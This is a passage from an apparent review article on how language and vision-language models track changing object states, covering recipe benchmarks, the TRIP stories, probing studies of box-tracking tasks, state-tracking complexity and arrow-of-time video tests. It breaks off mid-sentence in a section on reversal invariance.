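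Ingredient usage comes closest to testing irreversible change. The correct answer is "true" until the first step that processes the ingredient, and "false" for the rest of the recipe. However, chopping an onion, melting butter and frying an egg all change the answer in the same way, so a model can do well without knowing which of these a cook could undo.

The models had to answer without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also fine-tuned every open model, training it further on 316 examples from 60 of the annotated recipes. Each example asked for the complete world state after a given step. The other 40 annotated recipes supplied the usage and tracing questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after fine-tuning. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published.

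| Model | Step reference | Ingredient usage | Ingredient tracing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0 → 18 | 51 → 51 | 46 → 11 | 32 → 27 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 22 → 71 | 62 → 71 | 84 → 75 | 56 → 72 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 60 → 63 | 52 → 57 | 84 → 86 | 65 → 68 |
| Swallow 3.1, 8B | 33 → 35 | 54 → 53 | 55 → 44 | 47 → 44 |
| Swallow 3.1, 70B | 76 → 81 | 76 → 88 | 79 → 82 | 77 → 84 |
| Swallow 3.3, 70B | 43 → 50 | 70 → 83 | 88 → 86 | 67 → 73 |
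| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 20 → 19 | 51 → 51 | 67 → 67 | 46 → 46 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 39 → 57 | 61 → 66 | 76 → 75 | 59 → 66 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 51 → 66 | 76 → 87 | 82 → 79 | 69 → 77 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 84 → 87 | 73 → 86 | 70 → 71 | 76 → 82 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 88 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, 7B (with photo) | 9 → 15 | 50 → 50 | 52 → 23 | 37 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL, 32B (with photo) | 24 → 28 | 74 → 81 | 75 → 66 | 58 → 58 |
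| Qwen 2.5-VL, 72B (with photo) | 88 → 92 | 66 → 95 | 89 → 89 | 81 → 92 |

Every model with at least 14 billion parameters scored higher on average after fine-tuning, and every model with 7 or 8 billion scored lower. The researchers suggest that a model needs at least 10 billion parameters to learn to infer states from recipes. The evidence for that threshold is weak because the text-only 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only 0.3 points, and the small Llama model was so poor at Japanese that it probably didn't understand the instructions. Its initial score on step references was 0.2%, far below chance.

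Fine-tuning made the larger models better at judging whether an ingredient was still untouched, but no model improved reliably at tracing where an ingredient had gone. This is surprising because the training examples were lists of exactly the items covered by the tracing questions.

The models labelled VL are vision-language models, which received a photo of the finished dish along with the recipe. At 72 billion parameters, the vision-language model beat its text-only counterpart by 5 points before fine-tuning and by 10 points after. The researchers suggest that the photo makes the course of the recipe clearer, or that the model had learned from step-by-step cooking pictures during its original training. But at 7 and 32 billion parameters the text-only models did better, so the results don't show that pictures help in general. The two kinds of model also differ in other ways besides the photo.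 Running the vision-language models without the photo would show how much it contributed.

Even the best fine-tuned model made mistakes when a cook threw food away or divided it. In one recipe, the cook discards the oil from a frying pan and then makes a sauce in the same pan. The model predicted that the sauce contained the oil. The annotators disagreed, although some oil might remain in the pan if the cook only tipped it out. In another recipe, the cook sets aside some of a marinade as a dipping sauce and puts fish in the rest. When asked which items contained soy sauce, the model listed the leftover marinade but not the fish.

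These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first. A current model that works through the recipe step by step would probably do better.

### Stories that cannot happen

Asking a model directly about an object's state reveals that the state matters. *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a less direct test, called TRIP, in which the model chooses which of two stories could happen. In one story, Ann sits down, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil, opens a book and hears the telephone ring. The other story is the same except that, in the last sentence, she writes in the book.

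Crowd workers wrote everyday household stories of at least five sentences. Other workers then made each story impossible by replacing one sentence with another that made sense on its own. This ruled out sentences such as "Tom ate the spoon", which a model could reject without reading the rest. Most of the impossible stories contain a single conflict, in which one sentence creates a state that makes a later sentence impossible. In one story, the model has to remember that the telephone has no power while Ann uses her pencil and book.

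TRIP scores a model in three stages, and each stage after the first requires success at the previous one. Accuracy means choosing the possible story. Consistency means also finding the two sentences that conflict in the other story. Verifiability means also naming the physical states that cause the conflict, using a list of 20 properties such as whether something has power, is wet or is in pieces.

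Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *From Heuristic to Analytic*, later tested stronger systems on the same stories.

| System | Chose the possible story | Also found the clashing sentences | Also named the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 11% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on TRIP (2021) | 73% | 19% | 9% |
| Best system trained on TRIP (2023) | 94% | 75% | 41% |
| InstructGPT, three separate prompts | 71% | 41% | 7% |
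| InstructGPT, one chain of answers | 73% | 48% | 24% |

The best system in the table recognised the possible story 94% of the time but could fully explain fewer than half of the test cases. The 94% alone therefore greatly overstates how well the system tracked physical states.

Training on the final choice seems to encourage shortcuts. On a separate set of stories, RoBERTa gave a fully correct explanation in 10.6% of cases when trained on the states and the clashes but not the choice of story. When Storks and colleagues added the choice of story to the training, that share fell to 0.9%. A version trained only to choose the story reached up to 97% accuracy without producing any states.

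RoBERTa also had trouble using physical states it had predicted correctly. In 31% of cases, it predicted the states in the two conflicting sentences correctly but did not identify the conflict. For example, it could label the telephone as having no power after one sentence and as needing power in a later one, but not mark the two sentences as conflicting.

Zhang and colleagues improved the explanations from InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, by changing the order of the questions. The model chose the story first, then found the sentences and finally named the states, with each answer visible when it gave the next. This raised the share of full explanations from 7% to 24%. Asking the model to think step by step about each question separately raised it only to 11%. However, a model that names the states after choosing the story may be justifying its choice rather than showing how it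 chose.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. One wrong state in either sentence makes the whole explanation count as wrong, and a model has to use the dataset's categories. The annotators agreed less on states (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on which sentences clash (0.93). In one story, Mary throws a doughnut in the trash and then eats it. The official explanation is that the doughnut had become inedible, but many people would say that she could still eat it, even though she probably shouldn't.

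The same study turned ProPara into a test of this kind. The model had to choose which of two paragraphs describes a substance such as carbon dioxide being converted into something else, then find the sentence where this happens and name the product. The best fine-tuned system chose the right paragraph 95% of the time and got all three answers right 57% of the time. InstructGPT chose the right paragraph 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and got all three answers right 21% of the time.

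TRIP mixes changes that people can undo with changes that they cannot easily undo. Ann's telephone needs only a plug. In another story, a box is already in pieces when somebody tries to open it, which is harder to put right. The main scores don't separate the two kinds of story, but a small addition would make the difference count:

- Ann unplugs the telephone, plugs it back in and hears it ring.
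- Tom fries an egg, puts it in the fridge overnight and whisks it in the morning.

The telephone story is possible again because Ann has restored the earlier state, but the egg story is still impossible. A model that only checks whether an early sentence conflicts with a later one would reject both stories, and a model that treats any step in between as a repair would accept both.

### Writing the state down

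One way to help a model remember is to have it write down the current facts. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a TextWorld cooking game. The player types commands to walk through a house, collect ingredients and prepare a recipe, and sees a description of only one room at a time. The model reads what has happened so far and writes a "belief state", a list of short facts such as the player's location and whether a potato is raw. The food labels include raw, cooked, burned, uncut, sliced and fried.

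The researchers compared two designs. In the strict one, the model writes its list and then has to predict what comes next from only that list and the player's action. If the list leaves out the fact that the potato is cooked, the model has no other way to recover it. In the leaky one, the model can also use the whole history, so it can predict well even if its list is useless.

Both designs learned by trial and error, with rewards for predicting the game's next message correctly. These are the F1 scores for the largest model they tested, which has 32 billion parameters:

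| What the researchers scored | Design | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written facts | Strict | 33 | 31 | 25 |
| Written facts | Leaky | 31 | 24 | 14 |
| Predicted game message | Strict | 73 | 66 | 60 |
| Predicted game message | Leaky | 72 | 58 | 50 |

The designs scored almost the same after one step. After nine, the score for the leaky model's written facts had fallen by more than half, and the strict model's by about a quarter. The strict design also did better over nine steps with 4 billion parameters, so its advantage did not come only from using a large model. Even the best lists of facts were far from complete or correct.

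Gao and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the strict design with a game in which the player leaves a bathroom for a corridor. The leaky model predicted that the player was still in the bathroom, while the strict model correctly predicted the corridor. But the strict model also listed the cookbook as fried. Because the model is instructed to keep every fact that the next action does not affect, that entry should stay in the list for the rest of the game.

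The scores are weak evidence about persistence in particular, because they combine facts about food with facts about doors and rooms. They also count only the facts needed for the game's next message. If the player cooks a potato, leaves it in the kitchen and walks into the garden, the potato's state is not one of those facts, so a model that correctly keeps "cooked" on its list would lose points. A better test would send the player through several more rooms and back to the kitchen, then check whether the model still lists the potato as cooked.

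## How language models store and update states internally

In the cooking game, the model wrote its facts down, so a researcher could check whether the potato was still listed as cooked. Usually a model writes no list. For example, it might process a sentence in which Anna fries an egg, then several more sentences, and then answer a question about the egg. It could answer correctly by updating an internal record when it processes the frying sentence and carrying that record forward, or by searching the earlier text for what happened to the egg only after it reaches the question.

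People track states both by keeping a mental record and by searching back for what happened. A cook remembers that the onions are already in, or looks back at the recipe. A record stays wrong if it misses an update, while a search can pick out the wrong event, for example when the story contains two eggs. Researchers have studied state tracking mostly with beakers, boxes and swapped objects, so their evidence concerns persistence, and little of it involves irreversible changes.

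### Beakers of coloured liquid

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for an internal record of changing physical states in two early models, T5 and BART. Each text listed the contents of seven beakers and then gave instructions, such as draining one beaker or pouring it into another. The researchers trained the models further on such texts, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read each beaker's current contents from the models' internal states for the words that first described it. T5 and BART process a passage as a whole, so the internal states for its opening words can reflect what happens later.

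The probe on T5 was right for 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got all seven beakers right in 14.3% of cases, while the no-change assumption never got all seven right.

Li and colleagues also edited the states directly and found that this affected what the model wrote. They took one text in which the first beaker is drained and another in which the second is drained, then copied the states for the second beaker's description from the second text into the model's run on the first. Neither text describes a situation in which both beakers are empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 then generated were possible in that situation, compared with 37.9% without the edit.

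Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that the probe was scored mostly on easy cases. Because each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, 62.7% of the beakers were still in their starting state. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and ended up empty, often because of an instruction to drain them, which alone reveals the answer. The probe scored 86.8% on these easy cases and 3.1% on the remaining 12.4% of beakers.

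Draining a beaker leaves it empty whatever it held before, so a model can predict the result without tracking the earlier contents. Kim and Schuster reasonably treat this as a shortcut that a test of tracking should exclude. But many irreversible changes also erase the effect of earlier states. Burning toast to ash, for example, gives the same result whether or not the toast was buttered.

### Seven boxes and a hundred objects

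Kim and Schuster designed the box task to avoid such shortcuts. Seven boxes hold up to three objects each, drawn from a set of 100. Each of the twelve operations that follow puts an object into a box, takes one out or moves one to another box. After every operation, the model must complete a sentence about the contents of each box. For example, if Box 1 holds a cup and Box 2 holds a key, and someone moves the key to Box 1 and takes out the cup, Box 1 contains the key. An answer is correct only if it lists every object in the box and no others.

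A program chose the objects and operations at random, so knowing where things usually are doesn't help a model. No operation empties a box in one go, because that would let a model ignore everything that came before. In another version, the worked examples in the prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test.

When Kim and Schuster tested whether language models could track the contents of boxes, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. A GPT-3.5 model did better, and still listed a box's contents correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on it. All the GPT-3.5 models they compared had been trained on large amounts of code as well as text, and all beat the GPT-3 models, which had been trained mainly on text. Kim and Schuster suggest that code encourages tracking because understanding a program requires following the values of its variables.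 *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported the link with the same task on openly available models, including Llama 2 and Gemma.

Training mainly on text still helped. After further training on the box task, T5 became nearly perfect at it. A copy that started from random values instead of pretrained ones mostly answered that boxes were empty.

Newer results suggest that entity tracking is less rare than it seemed. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models and people on more natural stories. Models with fewer than a billion parameters could do the task, and large enough models were more accurate than people. The models also handled made-up words and improbable objects, so they were not relying on which things usually go together.

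Kim and Schuster admit that few people could keep track of seven boxes from memory, but they had no trouble themselves when they could look back at the text. A language model can likewise draw on any earlier word when it answers.

### Finding the contents only when asked

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models doing the box task do something close to looking back. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on code, and checked many of the results on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

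Tang and colleagues trained several sets of probes on the model's states at the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the", just before the model names an object. The "global" probes predicted which box, if any, held each object. Their accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The "local" probes predicted only whether each object was in Box 1, and their accuracy reached nearly 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Another set easily identified which objects the text had mentioned. The model's state therefore contained information about Box 1, but no readable map of all seven boxes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

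The 0.9 slightly overstates how well the probes do, because most of the objects in a text are not in Box 1 and a probe can score well by usually answering "no". The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it.

The model might have recorded the contents somewhere else, so further probes tested the box number in each operation, where a model that updates as it goes could store the new contents. In CodeLlama, these probes found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they assigned to a box belonged there. For Llama, the figures were 51% and 15%.

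The model Tang and colleagues studied seems to collect the relevant pieces of the text all at once, rather than work through the operations one by one across its layers after it reaches the question. If it worked through them in order, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but Tang and colleagues found no such order.

The researchers then traced how the model finds what a box contains. Attention heads, which are parts of the model, carry information from earlier words to later ones. When the text describes someone putting a watch into a box, some heads link the watch to the box number. When the question names that box, other heads pass on the watch's position in the text, and heads in later layers use that position to retrieve the word "watch". The model handles an object added to a box much like one that was there from the start.

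Removal is harder to explain, because the model has to leave something out. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence that removes it. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text but raised the score of the removed object much less, so the removed object fell in the ranking. It also fell when the sentence removed it from a box that the question didn't ask about.

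Further probes could detect that an object had been removed, both at the object's name and at the box number. Erasing this information at the box number had no effect, but when the researchers erased it at the object's name in early layers, the model named the object again. So the model uses a tag attached to the object itself rather than to its being in a particular box. If a jar is removed from Box 2, for example, the tag suppresses "jar" as an answer about any box.

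This shortcut never fails in the original task because there is only one object of each kind and a removed object never comes back. Removal is effectively irreversible, so suppressing the word for the rest of the text gives the right answer.

### Where the shortcut fails

The tag should cause errors when those conditions change. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations and counted how often the models wrongly left the object out. For the texts where this happened, they erased the tag and checked whether the models now included the object.

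| Situation | Object left out, CodeLlama-13B | Object left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Fixed by erasing the tag, CodeLlama-13B | Fixed by erasing the tag, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a coin from Box 0, but the coin is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a coin, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Someone removes a coin from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

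All three predictions held for CodeLlama. Llama made fewer of these errors and almost always handled the returning coin correctly, so the 50% in the last row is based on only a few texts. Erasing the tag helped CodeLlama least with the returning coin, probably because the model also has to determine that the coin went back in after it came out.

The top row is the weakest evidence of a mistake. Removing a coin from a box that doesn't contain it is an odd instruction, so a reader might suppose the writer got the box number wrong and wanted the coin gone.

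CodeLlama also did poorly on the box task in the format that most of these experiments used, which had no instructions or worked examples. After one relevant operation, it listed the full contents correctly only 5% of the time, or 13% if empty boxes are excluded. Llama scored 29% in that format but 91% with two worked examples. The experiments on single operations used cases in which the model at least began its answer correctly. Even so, the results come from older base models that had to answer immediately, and a stronger model may use a different method.

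### A second vase

Tang and colleagues studied removal, not destruction, so applying their result to broken objects is an inference. Suppose Mia knocks the vase off the shelf and it smashes. She later buys another vase of the same kind and puts it on the shelf. A model that attaches a "removed" tag to the word "vase" might answer that the shelf is empty, which correctly treats the old vase as gone for good but leaves out the new one. CodeLlama's results suggest that it would often make this mistake and that Llama rarely would. But if a second vase had been in the hall all along, even Llama might sometimes leave it out.

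The same shortcut could make a model look better than it is. After Anna fries the last egg in the house, the model might correctly answer that she has no raw egg only because it suppresses "raw egg" from then on. A test could detect this with a second version in which a neighbour brings Anna another egg before she starts on the mayonnaise.

Cooking also differs from removal because the egg is still there afterwards. The model has to stop representing the egg as raw but keep representing the egg itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether models use a similar tag for properties.

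### Moving a state between histories

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found signs that a model does carry a state forward before the question arrives. They mostly studied how far models can count. They could change a model's running count by replacing its internal states for the last few items with states from a longer or shorter sequence. They then tried the same edit on an object-tracking task with one model, Gemma 4 26B.

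Suppose a red, a blue and a green object start at A, B and C.

| History | First swap | Second swap | Final order at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the model reads | A and B | B and C | Blue, green, red |
| The donor | A and C | B and C | Green, red, blue |

The line describing the second swap is identical in both histories, but the objects end up in different places. Dai and Fan took the model's internal states for that line from its run on one history, the donor, and copied them into its run on the other, leaving the text unchanged. The model should give the donor's locations if those states carry the current arrangement, or the locations that follow from the unchanged text if it just uses the earlier text to work out the answer.

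The experiments used three to five objects, and donor histories in which the first swap was either different or missing. The sham edit wrote the model's own states back in. The upper limit came from copying over everything the model had stored for the donor history. The percentages show how often the model gave the donor's location for an object that should have been somewhere else.

| Objects | First swap in the donor history | Transplant | Sham edit | Everything copied |
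|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Different | 56% | 16% | 71% |
| 3 | Missing | 59% | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | Different | 29% | 13% | 65% |
| 4 | Missing | 47% | 39% | 92% |
| 5 | Different | 28% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | Missing | 44% | 32% | 91% |

Over all 738 questions, the model gave the donor's answer 42% of the time after the transplant, 22% after the sham edit and 77% when everything was copied. The sham figure is above zero because the model makes mistakes even without a transplant. When the donor history has no first swap, a model that fails to account for that swap gives the donor's answer by mistake, which probably explains why the sham figures are higher in those rows. With four objects and a missing swap, the transplant added only 8 percentage points.

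After the edit, the model still correctly named the locations involved in the first swap in all 48 histories of every condition, so the edit had not simply replaced the information the model had taken from the text. Dai and Fan had discarded an earlier design that failed this check. In that design, the donor differed in the last swap. Copying the states from the line describing that swap moved every object as predicted (144 of 144), but the model then also reported the donor's swap instead of the one in its own text.

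The effect almost vanished when the model reasoned before answering. The researchers reran histories in which the transplant had changed the answer, this time with reasoning on, and the model put the object in the right place in 38 of 39 cases. In its reasoning, the model restated the starting positions and applied both swaps in order, so it worked out the arrangement again from the text.

### Why the two studies differ

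Tang and colleagues found no readable record before the question, whereas Dai and Fan changed answers by copying states from before the question. The difference in models may explain these results. Dai and Fan used Gemma 4, which is about two years newer than Llama 3.1 and was trained to follow instructions, while Tang and colleagues used base models. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, because Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma and showed no record either.

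The tasks also differ in whether operations name the objects they move, which probably matters more. Operations in the box task do, so a model asked which box holds the jar can find the sentences that mention the jar. Swaps name only locations, so a model can't tell which objects "Swap the objects in B and C" moves unless it knows what the earlier swaps left there. Tang and colleagues suggest that models have less need to keep a running state when the objects are named. Within the box task, GPT-3.5 also did worse when some operations moved everything in one box to another without listing the contents.

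The methods also measure different things. Tang and colleagues looked for information that a simple classifier could read from a single word. This method could miss a record that is spread over several words or stored in a form the classifier can't read. Dai and Fan replaced the states of twelve or thirteen tokens in most of the model's layers at once. Their result shows that something in those states affects the answer, but it may not be a complete map of where everything is. A trace of the donor's first swap might be enough to push some answers towards the donor's locations.

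The studies may not conflict, because a model could keep a partial running state when the task requires one and look everything up when the text allows it. Running both methods on the same model with both tasks would help settle this, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

### Eggs, ice and cups

Basic algebra shows why the two tasks have different requirements and how changes to eggs and ice compare with them. We can treat an event as an update, a rule that turns each possible state into a new one. We write h for heating an egg long enough to take it to the next stage.

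| Starting state | Heated once (h) | Heated twice (h²) | Heated three times (h³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Cooked | Burnt | Burnt |
| Cooked | Burnt | Burnt | Burnt |
| Burnt | Burnt | Burnt | Burnt |

The last two columns are the same, so

$$h^3 = h^2$$

If an egg starts raw, heating it more than twice has no further effect, so a model needs to track only whether the egg has been heated zero times, once or more than once.

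Melting (m) and freezing (f) follow a different rule. Melting leaves water liquid whatever it was before, and freezing leaves it solid. With the earlier event written on the left,

$$mf = f \qquad fm = m$$

Melting and freezing are both resets, so if someone melts and refreezes an ice cube fifty times, only the last event determines its state.

Swapping two cups (s) twice puts them back where they were, so s² is the same as doing nothing and s³ is the same as s. Repeating the swap alternates between the two arrangements without ever settling on one. Mathematicians call a set of updates a group if each one can be undone by an update in the set. With several cups, the order of the swaps also matters, and leaving out a single swap can change the final arrangement.

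*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, which it compares to ways of changing a variable in a computer program. Each level includes the ones above it in this table.

| Level | In a program | In a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | Set a value once and never change it | Heating an egg |
| Aperiodic | Replace the old value with a new one | Melting and freezing water |
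| Soluble | Add to the current value, starting again from zero after a maximum | Pressing an on/off button |
| General | Swap the values of two variables | Swapping five or more cups |

The definition of the r-trivial level comes very close to the planning researchers' definition of irreversible change. Let M be the set of all the overall updates that a series of events can produce, including doing nothing (written 1). For an update x in M, let xM be the set of overall updates that are still possible once x has happened. A problem is r-trivial if xM and yM are the same only when x and y are the same. For the egg, these sets shrink at each step:

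$$1M = \{1, h, h^2\} \qquad hM = \{h, h^2\} \qquad h^2M = \{h^2\}$$

Each heating that has an effect permanently rules something out. For the ice, melting (m) and freezing (f) are different updates, but mM and fM are both {m, f}. Each can follow the other, so nothing is ruled out. The problem is therefore not r-trivial, since r-triviality requires every change to be irreversible.

A melted snowman combines the two patterns, so a model needs to store whether the water is frozen as a fact it can overwrite, and the loss of the snowman as a permanent one.

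### What a transformer can work out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers however long the text is. Each layer processes all the words in parallel. A calculation that must step through a long series of events one at a time can therefore require more layers than the model has.

One-way changes don't need that kind of calculation. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that a single attention layer can check whether an event has occurred anywhere earlier in the text. That is enough to track a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an egg has been cracked. A stack of such layers can track changes with several stages, such as raw, cooked and burnt. Problems in which a state can never return once it has been left are called r-trivial. Under strict limits on numerical precision, these are exactly the problems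 that transformers can solve at every length, although this result depends on details of the arithmetic.

To track whether ice is frozen or melted, a layer has to find the most recent melting or freezing and ignore the rest. One layer of idealised attention, which puts all its weight on the best match, can do this. Ordinary attention spreads its weight more, and with limited precision it can't solve every aperiodic problem for inputs of every length.

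Permutations such as swaps have no such shortcut, because the model can't stop at one event or use only the last one. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of the kind studied can solve the general permutation problems for sequences of every length. Reversible changes can therefore be harder to track than irreversible ones, because an event that can be undone doesn't necessarily erase what came before it.

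The box task is like the ice example in that the latest operation naming an object determines its state, in this case its location. A model can therefore do well by looking up that operation. Moving the whole contents of one box to another is harder to track this way because the operation doesn't have to name the objects it moves. For example, if Box 3 is empty, moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, then those of Box 2 to Box 1, then those of Box 3 to Box 2 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. Dai and Fan's task consists entirely of swaps, so a model needs a running state much more there.

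Work on the hierarchy also included building a benchmark, StateBench, and training small transformers on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic problems well but not the general ones. On longer sequences, they became less reliable even on the easier levels. Performance held for one type until sequences were about ten times as long as in training, but declined for the other as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

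They also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without special training. These models did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic problems, but their performance on the soluble and general ones fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The r-trivial scores, however, are weak evidence about how models track physical changes, such as those to an egg. The researchers created those problems by replacing every new value with the variable's starting value, so a model can answer by copying the start, as it could for a question about a box that nobody has touched. The aperiodic problems are better evidence because their variables do change. Their assignments resemble a sentence such as "the toast is now burnt," which gives the toast a new state.

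A recipe has perhaps a dozen steps, so it is far shorter than the sequences on which the strongest models fail. Most steps cook, cut or mix something or change its temperature, and most of the recipe's changes belong to the easier levels. A shortage of layers is therefore unlikely to explain why a model gets an ingredient's state wrong. It is also unlikely to explain CodeLlama's trouble with the coin that someone took out and put back. An idealised layer could solve that problem by finding the latest sentence about the coin, but CodeLlama had learned a method that often ignores sentence order.

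Wording may explain some of the kitchen errors. On StateBench, small pretrained models were nearly perfect on r-trivial problems in one format and close to chance when the same problems described spreadsheet cells. A StateBench problem also states each new value, whereas a recipe usually leaves the model to infer it. Researchers could test how much this matters by adding the new state after every step of a recipe, such as "the onions are now brown and soft", and asking the same questions again. If the errors disappeared, the model's problem would be working out what each step did, not combining the steps.

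## Judging and planning around changes that cannot be undone

A model can keep track of every ingredient in a recipe and still write a plan that spoils the dish if it doesn't represent which steps can't be undone. Some researchers test for this by showing models a film and asking whether it runs forwards or backwards. Others have models write plans and check whether a plan does damage that no later step can repair.

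### Films that run backwards

Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues (2023), in *VILMA*, tested whether early video-language models could match a change on film with the right description. The 998 change-of-state items pair a video with a correct caption and a false one. For a video of someone folding paper, the false caption can differ in four ways:

| What the false caption changes | Correct caption | False caption |
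|---|---|---|
| The action | Someone folds the paper | Someone unfolds it |
| The state before | The paper starts unfolded | It starts folded |
| The state after | The paper ends folded | It ends unfolded |
| The whole sequence | Unfolded, folding, folded | Folded, unfolding, unfolded |

The last false caption describes a common event, so a model can't reject it as implausible and has to check the direction of the change in the video. Because paper can be unfolded, the folding items don't test whether a model knows that some changes are permanent. Across the benchmark's five tests, which also covered counting and spatial relations, video models did no better than models built for still images. Their scores fell when Kesen and colleagues also required them to pass an easier check, such as recognising the object in the video.

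Later studies reversed the video instead of the caption. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) used clips from a 2023 psychology experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second scenes, each once forwards and once backwards. They mistook 39% of the reversed clips for normal ones but misjudged only 9% of the forward ones. Matta and colleagues left out back-and-forth movements, which often look natural either way. The remaining 212 clips show things falling, scattering, coming apart, joining or moving forwards. In one reversed clip, a chunk of snow rises from the ground and settles on a roof.

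| Who judged the clips | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning effort | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.5% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The human score is high partly because the benchmark leaves out the clips that people found hardest. With those included, people were correct about 78% of the time, still far more often than any of the models.

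Most of the models were heavily biased towards "forward", and GPT-4o gave that answer for 87% of the clips. Gemini's accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.7% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. GPT-4.1 scored about the same with all 30 frames per second as with four, so the errors weren't simply due to the models seeing too few frames.

*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) reports similar results on 613 other videos. Nearly all the openly available models gave the same answer regardless of the video, and GPT-4o scored 53% to 54%. When the researchers asked for a description instead, Qwen2.5-VL described someone unwrapping an object whether the clip ran forwards or backwards. They suggest that the model may have defaulted to the more common phrase. *ArrowGEV* (2026) reports a related error when Qwen2.5-VL was asked to find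 the moment an event occurs, such as a door opening. The model still marked such moments in reversed footage, where the door closes.

Like Friedman's backward films for children, these tests show what happens when nobody intervenes, not whether somebody could undo it. Several of the categories that Matta and colleagues call irreversible also include changes that people undo every day. A car can back up, and someone who has put two things together can often take them apart. The category closest to a broken vase or a cut apple is division by hand or tool, and the models did comparatively well on it.

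### Where the order of the frames gets lost

A video-language model has three main parts. An encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, a projector compresses those lists and converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts separately to find where information about whether the video runs forward or backward is lost.

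They first trained a small classifier to tell forward from backward films using only an encoder's output. The classifier scored about 50% with encoders that mostly process a video as a series of separate pictures. It scored 88.8% with the best encoder designed to follow changes across frames, almost exactly the human score on the same clips.

The projector could then destroy this information. With one common type, the Q-Former, the complete model stayed near chance even after training on forward and reversed videos. With a simpler projector that kept the frames in order, a model using the same encoder reached 95.1% accuracy. When that projector merged neighbouring moments to save space, accuracy depended on how much it merged, and fell as low as 78.8%.

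The team's best model scored 98.1%, well above the human score. A model with the same design that wasn't trained to recognize which direction films were playing scored 50.7%, so the design wasn't enough without relevant examples. Some of the best model's training videos came from the same collection as the test clips, which may have made the scenes more familiar. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the version trained on videos from a different collection scored 95.1%.

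A low score on reversed clips is poor evidence about what the language model has learned from text. In one reversed clip of an arm-wrestling match, Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly described how a match normally goes but missed that the losing arm was rising from the table. Outsiders cannot check whether GPT-5 or Gemini fails for the same reason, because their designs are secret.

A model could reach 98% by learning what reversed motion looks like, so a high score doesn't show that it has learned which changes a person could undo. Xue and colleagues also improved their models' scores by rewarding them for describing the forward and backward versions of a video differently. One model's score rose from 51.6% to 72.6% on one set of films, while a newer model from the same family improved only from 51.6% to 54.8%.

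### Does next-word training ignore direction?

A model trained only on text has to learn about irreversible changes from the order in which writing describes events. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that standard training gives the model no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

The argument concerns the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small. It adds up how improbable the model found each token, given the tokens before it. Sahasrabudhe sets out to prove that for any model θ and collection of texts D, there is a matching model Ψ(θ) that has the same loss on the reversed texts T(D):

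$$L(\theta; D) = L(\Psi(\theta); T(D))$$

The proof assumes that the tokenizer splits the reversed text into the same tokens in mirrored order, and that the model can handle mirrored positions. The proof then runs the same network over the reversed text from the other end. The result is true but shows less than it seems to, because the two reversals cancel out, just as a reversed film looks normal in a projector that also runs backwards.

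An ordinary model that reads the reversed text from its new beginning has a different task. It must predict each word from the words that originally came after it. Even so, the best possible loss is the same, because the probability of a whole text can be worked out from either end:

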